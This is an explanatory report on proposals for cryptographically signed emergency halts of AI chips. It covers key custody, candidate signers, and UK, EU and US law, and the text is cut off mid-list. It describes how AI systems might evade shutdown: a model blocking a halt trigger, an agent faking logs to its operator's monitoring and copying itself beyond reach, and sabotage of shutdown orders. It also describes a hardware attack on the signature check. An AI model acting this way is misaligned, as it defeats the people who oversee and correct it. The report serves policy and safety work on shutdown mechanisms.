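# Who could order and sign an emergency halt of AI chips, and how the keys would be held

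## How a signed halt of AI chips would work

A signed halt is a proposed way to stop AI chips using cryptographically signed messages. Each chip would contain a circuit that checks the signatures. In some designs the chip stops when it receives a valid order, and in others it stops when its current permission expires without a valid renewal. Making a valid message requires a secret number called the signing key, so whoever holds the key controls the chips. The main proposals date from 2024 or later. The proposed uses include disabling smuggled chips, enforcing agreements between countries about AI development, and cutting off computing power if a developer found that a common way of building AI produced dangerous systems.

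A signed halt would apply to accelerators, which are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic involved in training and running AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). There are few enough of these chips that controlling them is conceivable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Only a handful of companies design and manufacture them.

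### Keys, signatures and firmware

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers called keys. The owner keeps the signing key (also called the private key) secret, computes the public key from it, and can give the public key to anyone. That computation takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie (2025) proposes ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, for AI chips. The signing key is a whole number *d*. The public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an agreed curve and *dG* means *d* copies of *G* added together. To sign a message, the keyholder condenses it into a number *z*, picks a random number *k*, takes *r* from the first coordinate of *kG*, and sends *r* and *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*. (Division here and below is modulo a fixed prime.) The chip then computes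 (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*. If the signature is valid, this sum equals *kG*, so its first coordinate gives *r* and the chip accepts. Changing even one letter of the message changes *z*, and the check fails.

The chip needs *Q* for this, but not *d*. An attacker who takes a chip apart therefore finds no secret that would help to forge a message. The attacker could instead try to replace *Q* with his own public key, so designers want a fused key, meaning a public key or its fingerprint that the factory writes permanently into the chip. Petrie would make it part of the circuit pattern, since a key burned in after manufacture leaves more room for error or sabotage. The drawback is that nobody can change a fused key later. The signing key, *d*, would sit in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that produces signatures but does not release the key.

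Some of this machinery is already in use. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees that devices with Secure Boot run only manufacturer-signed firmware, the low-level code beneath a device's ordinary software. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory so that an owner cannot return to an older release. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. If they are right, a chipmaker's firmware key could already do most of what a halt key would need to do. In a known attack, however, someone with physical access to a device briefly disturbs its power supply at the exact moment of the signature check, and a chip without protection against this may accept code it should refuse.

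### How a chip checks a message

Petrie's design places thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the block refuses to do its part of the chip's work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and sends it to the authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
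3. The authoriser signs an operating licence that is valid for that nonce alone, and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against its built-in public key, and checks that the licence matches the nonce it has just issued.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working again.

Without the nonce, an owner could record one genuine licence and reuse it on the chip forever. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces and estimates that, after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. (His inputs multiply to 3.6 trillion, which makes a match even less likely.) The messenger does not have to be honest, because the block treats everything outside itself as untrusted.

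A rising serial number can also prevent old orders from being reused. Without such protection, anyone with a recording of last year's halt order could use it to stop the chips again, and last year's restart order could be used to undo today's halt. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. Each licence also names a single device, so it cannot unlock other chips. Serial numbers would suit a halt order better than nonces, because an order sent to a million chips at once cannot contain a fresh nonce from each of them unless every chip has reported one beforehand.

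### Halt by order and halt by lapse

Under halt by order, a chip runs until it receives a validly signed instruction to stop. Halt by lapse lets a chip run only while it holds a valid operating licence, so it stops if nobody renews the licence.

Petrie chose to halt chips by letting their authorization lapse because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection. The people most worth stopping have strong reasons to hide their chips this way. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, also warn that both a model and hostile humans may try to intercept or block a trigger that comes from outside. If the halt works by lapse, blocking messages causes the chip to stop, because its authorization is not renewed.

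A halt order stops chips faster than letting their licences lapse, provided the order arrives. Ma and Forzani expect the signature check to account for most of the delay on the chip, and in their simulations of an Nvidia A100 the slowdown settled within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. A lapse takes as long as the licences last. Petrie suggests a validity of days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users. For example, if every licence lasted three days, chips renewed at evenly spread times, and the authoriser stopped signing at noon on Monday, a third of the chips would stop by noon on Tuesday and the last of them at noon on Thursday. Petrie's counter measures operations, not hours, so a chip that sat idle with its power on would keep its allowance for later.

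Shorter licences would close that gap but require more signatures. With Petrie's inputs (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, two licences per block per day), the authoriser makes two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, unless one signature can serve many blocks. The key for these signatures has to sit in machines that are always running and in regular contact with the outside, whereas a key for halt orders might go unused for years and could stay in a vault.

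The two designs also fail in opposite ways.

| | Halt by order | Halt by lapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Stolen key** | The thief can stop chips. | The thief can keep chips running, whatever the rightful keyholder decides. |
| **Lost key** | Nobody can order a halt, and the chips run on. | Nobody can renew licences, and all the chips stop as their licences run out. |

The right-hand column follows Petrie, who lists both cases among the attacks on his system. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against loss. Because each backup could also be stolen, he wants separate keys for separate batches of chips and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign with a key.

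The table leaves out a simpler case, in which the key is safe but its holders cannot agree or do not answer. Under halt by order, the chips then keep running. Under halt by lapse, they stop, so anyone who can delay a signature for long enough can halt them.

Ma and Forzani propose limiting a chip's memory resources instead of shutting it down completely, because a complete shutdown also disables harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. In their simulations, cutting one such resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. This method would still require specifying whose signature the chip accepts.

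### The main proposals and who would sign

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early and influential version of this idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report mainly about export controls. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date, along with its operating licence if it needed one. CNAS pointed out that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, and estimated that leading firms could do the remaining work in 18 months to four years. The licence would come from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". The choice between them matters more than most of the engineering, because a manufacturer has customers to keep and a regulator is part of a state.

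Petrie's embedded off-switches are meant to avoid giving an attacker a single module to target. To use a locked chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this design weak in one respect, because the blocks are exposed all over the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie puts the question of who authorises use outside the scope of his paper, but mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as options. He leaves schemes that need the consent of several parties to future work.

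Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a more ambitious design in which a separate "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against a set of rules, such as a limit on the total computation in a training run. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering, and in the strongest version it permanently disables the accelerator if someone tries to break in. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect the greatest benefit in international governance, where rival states may have no inspector they all trust. The rules can change after the chip has left the factory, but only if enough "pre-specified stakeholders" approve. Petrie and Aarne do not name these stakeholders in their design goals. They allow an update to change the conditions for accepting later updates, so the first group of signers could transfer its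 power to another group or exclude others permanently.

O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, list how to issue licences as an open problem and call it primarily a policy question. That is a fair division of labour, but it leaves the hardest part to someone else. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) goes further. In its model, people whom a deployed AI agent affects contribute for or against its continued operation, and the result becomes a signed licence with a computation budget and an expiry date. The paper recognises that whoever holds the licence key is the real authority, and calls the key's custody "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". It names a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholder representatives who must sign together as possible holders,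 but does not choose among them. Its voting scheme is no guide to an emergency, because the model excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm and the paper prefers a pause with due process to an instant kill switch.

### What exists in late 2026

So far as public documents show, no accelerator on sale in late 2026 has either kind of halt. Nvidia, the largest maker, denied in August 2025 that its GPUs contain kill switches and argued, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that they never should. That statement covers only Nvidia's products, but surveys of the field support the same conclusion. Ansari rates on-chip metering, the category that includes both Petrie's blocks and flexHEG, as still needing research and development. Ma and Forzani describe enforcement mechanisms in general as mostly policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from. The closest commercial product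 is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent. It lets customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already own.

*Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, September 2026) reports on Sentry, an Nvidia product that can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary. Sentry is part of a platform that, according to Nvidia, controls which systems and data an agent can reach. The headline could mislead, because Sentry acts on the agent and does not make the accelerator wait for a signed licence.

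Pending American legislation does not clearly require a halt either. Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up without a proper export licence, which would have been a form of halt by lapse. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in November 2026, is about locating chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

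A decision to build the mechanism into new chips would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. For accelerators already in use, they suggest the quicker options of new firmware or software, which would have to rely on the existing hardware's limited security, or separately made add-on components.

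## Choosing who may order a halt

A valid signature proves that a message came from the keyholder, but not that the keyholder was right to send it or was the right person to decide.

In June 2026 the United States government stopped two AI models without any special hardware. The American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and by Friday the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic then disabled the models for all users, Americans included (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). It also called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The government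 ordered the halt, but the company carried it out, and did so more widely than ordered.

### Deciding, signing and carrying out

A signed halt of chips would involve three jobs, which proposals often fail to separate. Deciding means judging that an emergency justifies a halt, and choosing which chips to stop and for how long. Signing means using the key to turn that decision into a message the chips will accept (or, under halt by lapse, withholding the next licence). Carrying out means getting the chips to stop, including delivering the order and dealing with anyone who tries to block it.

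The law could limit the signer to checking that the right person gave the order. But a signer who can refuse is in effect a second decider, whatever the law intends. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed by Hall (2026) for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, suggests a chip that stops unless a message arrives every minute "from the authorities". That could mean a minister, a regulator's duty engineer or a company's server room, which would behave very differently in a crisis.

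The best account of the third job is *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper divides possible interventions into levels, from chips and buildings up to networks and software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can execute a shutdown order. They need not have developed the technology or own it. Interventions at any level can be narrow or broad. A network company can block one address or disconnect many, and an intervention at a data centre can shut off one chip or all the power.

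*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a software-level example, Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch". Its operator can stop a single request, a single AI agent or a company's entire account.

Feldgoise and colleagues want several practical questions answered before anyone issues an order: where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, how officials can reach them, and how anyone will check that it worked. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several intervention owners to act together. The holder of a halt key would be an unusual owner because it could stop chips in buildings it has never entered but could not see what those chips were doing.

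### Five candidates

The chipmaker already has the closest thing to a halt key, because it signs the firmware its chips will run. This gives it only slow and unreliable control over chips already in use, since an owner who distrusts an update can delay installing it. If the chips had a halt circuit, the chipmaker could sign a halt order in minutes, but it would be a poor judge of when to do so because it does not normally see what its customers are computing.

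A cloud company or data-centre operator can act fastest, at least on machines it knows to be involved, because it controls the power and the network connection. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. He also doubted that companies would use a switch if they had one, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. Operators would also respond more slowly if the warning came from outside. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign group's case for emergency powers, estimates that a developer who spotted a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach and persuade the right people.

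The government where the chips are located can compel the operator to shut them down, or send officials to cut the power, without a cryptographic key. It does need a law that allows this, and it needs to know whom to call. ControlAI argues that governments have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once. With the law, contacts and infrastructure in place, a halt within hours seems realistic.

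The government of the chipmaker's home country could reach further, because it could order the chipmaker to stop chips abroad. For most leading accelerators that government is the United States, and the Anthropic order shows that it can act within days of a product's release. Four days later, in the House of Commons, the chair of the science and technology committee cited the order as a reason to worry about Britain's reliance on American cloud companies. She also said that Amazon and Microsoft together held 70% to 80% of the public cloud market (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

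No international body has a comparable power today. The closest thing to a foundation for one is the finding in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware. But inspectors who can establish that a state broke an agreement can't necessarily stop its chips. An international body would probably be the slowest of the five, unless its members had agreed on the triggers beforehand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly recommends that governments define measurable capabilities that require a set response, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help.

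The entries below are mostly inferences from each candidate's position, since few of these powers exist yet.

| Candidate | Why it might hesitate | How it might misuse the power | Who would object most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker** | A halt harms its customers and its sales. | It could threaten a customer in a commercial dispute. | Cloud companies and foreign governments |
| **Data-centre operator** | It loses revenue while competitors keep running. | It could cut off a rival that rents its machines. | Governments that doubt a company will stop itself |
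| **Host government** | It fears driving AI companies abroad. | It could silence critics or put pressure on a foreign company. | Foreign owners of the chips |
| **Home government** | Its own companies bear much of the cost. | It could cut off another country in a trade dispute or a war. | Foreign buyers, especially rival states |
| **International body** | Its members disagree about the danger. | A group of members could hold back a competitor. | The states that lead in AI |

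These weaknesses are a reason to give the three jobs to different parties. The operator is the obvious party to carry out a halt. The host government has the best claim to decide for its own territory, since it answers to the people who would suffer from a needless halt or from a failure to order a necessary one. Choosing who signs is harder. If an American chipmaker signs alone, the US government can pressure it, and every other government then depends on US restraint.

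### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia denied that its GPUs contain kill switches and argued that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure, help hackers and hostile governments, and damage foreign trust in American technology. Much of this argument concerns secret controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, so it applies less well to a published mechanism with a divided key.

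Dividing the key weakens the claim that a halt circuit creates a single point of failure. If a valid order needs several independent keyholders, one thief or one corrupt employee cannot produce it. But the chips would still share a design, so a mistake in the circuit that checks signatures would be present in all of them. Nvidia favours defence in depth, which means layering protections so that no single flaw can shut a system down. A halt circuit is hard to reconcile with that principle because its purpose is to shut the system down. However, chips that accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer already depend on that manufacturer's key, and Nvidia does not consider this a reason to give up signed firmware.

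The claim about attackers depends on the type of halt. Splitting the key makes it harder to steal, which matters most under halt by order, where a thief could use the key to stop chips. Splitting it doesn't prevent attackers from blocking renewals under halt by lapse, and may make blocking easier because there are more people to obstruct. Nvidia also points out that its processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A halt limited to data-centre accelerators would spare many of those machines, but it would still affect a hospital that rents its computing from a cloud company.

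Publishing the design should help here, because a sound signature scheme does not depend on secrecy and outsiders can look for mistakes. Nvidia's own historical example, the Clipper chip, supports this. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving officials a way to recover the keys. Its encryption algorithm was secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the data field that officials needed for access, and so keep the encryption while escaping surveillance. A similar mistake in a halt circuit would let an owner keep using chips that the authorities believed they had stopped.

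Clipper is a worse precedent for hoping that a split key will win trust. The US government divided Clipper's keys between two agencies, but both belonged to the executive branch, and critics were not reassured. A Chinese or French buyer would have as little reason to be reassured by a rule that three American institutions must sign together. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and a driver would not welcome the remote just because the dealer disclosed it. Of Nvidia's three claims, the one about trust is the hardest to rebut. Disclosing the kill switch and dividing the key answer it only if the keyholders include someone the buyer trusts.

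The usual replies to Nvidia do not cover an emergency halt. In a December 2024 paper on hardware controls, CNAS contrasts Clipper with security modules that accept only legitimate firmware and so help to deter theft. The distinction is fair, but owners want protection from thieves, whereas a halt works against the owner. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, answers Nvidia by defending owner-controlled software that reports a chip's location. Like Nvidia, it opposes kill switches, and its defence could not extend to one because an unwilling owner could turn off any halt under their control.

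Other opponents object specifically to licences that someone must keep renewing. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, treats a fixed limit on linking chips together as much narrower and less controversial than licences.

### How foreign buyers react

An early dispute in China suggests how a halt circuit might affect sales. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had said the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied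 that its chips had backdoors and published its statement against kill switches five days later. Over the following weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. American proposals and talk of feasibility were enough for it to act, so a real mechanism under American control would presumably provoke a stronger response. The episode is weaker evidence about how much business chipmakers would lose over a halt circuit, because China was also trying to move its companies to domestic chips and had its own reasons to discredit the H20.

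Friendly countries have milder versions of the same worry. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports that when British peers called for an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems, one response was that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. In the June debate in Hansard, one MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Other MPs were meanwhile asking for a British power to shut down data centres. The two positions are compatible, since both amount to wanting Britain to control the switch.

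### The British proposal

The fullest recent draft of a host government's power to order a halt is *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), by the UK Labour MP Alex Sobel. Under the amendment, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament, with reasons, within seven days.

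Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency exercises, and complete a review before restarting. The regulations would also provide secure channels for the minister's orders. A signature could be useful there even without special chips, because an operator who receives a shutdown order needs to know that it is genuine.

The "kill switch" amendment proposed by MPs requires written notice of action already taken. It gives a right to go to the High Court over the minister's enforcement measures, such as closing premises after a suspected offence, but sets out no such right against the original shutdown order. The court could cancel or change the enforcement measures and award compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* (2026) describes broader protections, with operators getting as much notice as possible and the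 option of a High Court challenge.

The amendment also might not cover a dangerous model that a company was still training or using in-house, because it applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. Yet Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI and backed the amendment, said in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly that it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

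Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but it was not among the proposals the Commons voted on in June, which Valerie Vaz MP lists in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Some peers took up the idea before the House of Lords considered the bill. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to a BBC account that Slashdot relays in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable for much the same reason, Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za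 izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports.

This is a good argument against relying on a national switch to contain a model that runs worldwide. It hardly applies when an AI system is attacking British networks from a British data centre, because cutting the power there might end the attack.

On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to a Commons committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government proposed its own clause in October, which would let it inspect AI companies, require tests and punish refusal, and would cover some foreign developers. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten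 gaps in British law.

### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has gone further on paper. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying. It has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

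The procedure is better suited to a dangerous product than to an emergency lasting hours. The Commission must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern before it can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. National authorities can separately require an operator to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, by a deadline they set no more than 15 working days away.

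The Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling its use, but an Article 93 request goes to the company that provides the model. It does not require the chipmaker to sign anything, or a data centre to cut the power if the provider ignores the request.

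## United States law on ordering a halt

Congress has never passed a law for stopping AI chips in an emergency. A president who wanted to stop them would have to use older laws on foreign threats, exports, military supply, wartime communications and power shortages. Officials can issue orders under most of these laws within hours and without a hearing. A company that objects can go to court, but it has to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. The main difficulty is finding a law that covers an American company's model running on American-owned chips inside the United States.

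### Emergency economic powers

The broadest candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president can then compel or prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". Wilful disobedience carries up to 20 years in prison.

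If a Chinese company were running a dangerous model on rented accelerators in Virginia, the president could probably use IEEPA to make the cloud provider cut off the company's access the same day. The act might also apply to a chipmaker, because it covers "exercising any right, power, or privilege" over foreign-owned property. A government lawyer could argue that signing a halt order for a foreign customer's chips is an exercise of such a power.

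The argument fails if the model, the chips and the danger are all American. The Treasury interprets the word "interest" broadly, so a foreign shareholder or customer might satisfy the requirement for a foreign interest, but the threat would still come from inside the country.

The courts have narrowed IEEPA too. The act exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. An AI developer could claim the same protection for a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs.

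The act's text supports a halt more firmly than it supported tariffs, because it expressly covers preventing the use of property and never mentions tariffs. But three of the six justices in the majority also wanted clear authorisation from Congress before a president claimed a power of such economic importance. An order to stop every data centre in the country would invite that objection, but an order to stop one foreign customer's chips probably would not.

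### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department can use these powers quickly. In August 2022, for example, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. A company can still bring a constitutional challenge, but it has little other recourse because Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the usual court review of government agencies.

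The Commerce Department's export-control powers mostly govern where chips and technology may go. A company training a model in Texas on chips it bought in Texas is not exporting anything, so Commerce could not use these powers to switch the chips off. However, the department's regulations forbid anyone to "use" an item knowing that its export was illegal, so halting a smuggled chip would stop something already unlawful. Commerce could also try to make a working halt circuit a condition of future export licences, which would settle, before an emergency, whether it could legally halt those chips.

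### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as necessary "to promote the national defense", which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could order a cloud company to reserve its accelerators for government work and so stop a dangerous model from running on them. An order to leave the chips idle would be harder to defend, because Congress designed the act to get things made and delivered.

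The act shields companies from claims for damages when they break other contracts to comply, which might reassure a data-centre operator worried that customers will sue. The criminal penalties for refusing are small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

The act's main powers are also temporary. The 2018 renewal extended them only to 30 September 2025, so a halt ordered now would depend on a later extension still being in force.

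### Closing communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which some writers treat as an internet kill switch, gives the president two separate powers. The one that fits an AI emergency better has the stricter trigger, because the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war". He may then order "the closing of any facility or station for wire communication", which might cover the cables and network equipment that connect a data centre to the internet. In other national emergencies, he can close radio stations, as well as radio-emitting devices suitable for use as navigational aids over more than five miles, but this does not cover accelerators.

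An AI system attacking American networks would count as a threat of war only if a foreign state was behind it or the president was willing to call it one. The owners of closed facilities can claim compensation afterwards.

Cutting a data centre's connection would isolate its chips without stopping them. Chips under halt by lapse would still stop when their licences ran out, but under halt by order, the signed order might not reach chips that were already disconnected. Officials would have to send the order before cutting the connection, or carry it in by hand.

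### Cutting the power

The Federal Power Act contains two emergency powers, but neither is well suited to ordering a halt of AI chips. Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary require "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". Congress wrote it with shortages in mind, so it is much better suited to keeping electricity flowing than to cutting off a customer.

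Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is more promising. Once the president has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing, the secretary can order whatever emergency measures are needed "to protect or restore the reliability" of critical electric infrastructure. The secretary does not have to give notice or hold a hearing, and each order lasts up to 15 days. If an AI system were attacking the grid from a known data centre, the secretary could plausibly order the local utility to disconnect the building. The section would not apply to an attack on hospitals, because the grid would not be in danger. The section also refers to a "malicious act", and a court might have to decide whether software acting without human instructions can commit one.

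*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. It places cutting the power last among six escalating responses because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely. |
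| **2** | Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about. |
| **3** | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control. |
| **4** | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time. |
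| **5** | Compel companies to cut the network connections | Network companies and data-centre landlords | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack a suitable legal power. |
| **6** | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad. |

The white paper describes an imaginary mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gave it no control over the adapted copy or the hardware. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts if the companies involved won't act. They consider cutting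 grid power a weak fallback, partly because on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connections in two recent events.

Their conclusion concerns how fast officials could lawfully act in a moderately severe emergency, where the hardware is identifiable and the system cannot quickly copy itself elsewhere. They accept that officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. A government willing to do so might act faster.

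A signed halt would work despite backup generators, because the chips themselves would stop. If the order were addressed to every chip, nobody would have to find the model first, but everyone else's work would stop too. The legal authority to order a halt would still be missing. Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The engineers' proposals for halt circuits neglect the question of who should decide.

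### The president's own power

If no statute applied, the president could claim a power to act under the Constitution alone. The leading case on such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither.

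Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action and at its "lowest ebb" when the action went against Congress's will. He placed actions on which Congress had been silent in a "zone of twilight" between the two. A halt of American chips would probably fall in that zone today. The president's best argument would be that an AI system's attack on the country resembles an armed attack, which presidents may resist without waiting for Congress. That argument is much weaker if the system has only alarmed its testers.

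A new statute could reduce the president's room to act. Truman's case was weaker because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had rejected the idea in 1947. If Congress authorised AI shutdowns only under certain conditions, a president who ordered one without meeting them would be closer to acting against the will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest.

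The Supreme Court took nearly eight weeks to decide *Youngstown*, which was fast for such a case but very slow for an AI emergency. A halt with a doubtful legal basis could therefore achieve its purpose before any final ruling if the company obeyed. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic complied with an order that it publicly called disproportionate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026; the text on Lieu's website dates from ten days earlier. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

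The bill would apply to companies that operate a covered AI system, or something that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined $500 million or more from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that use or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes are exempt.

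Read literally, the revenue test could exclude the newest models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, even if its developer was rich. The secretary could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

**What counts as an incident.** The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had taken place. The bill lists four kinds:

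- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
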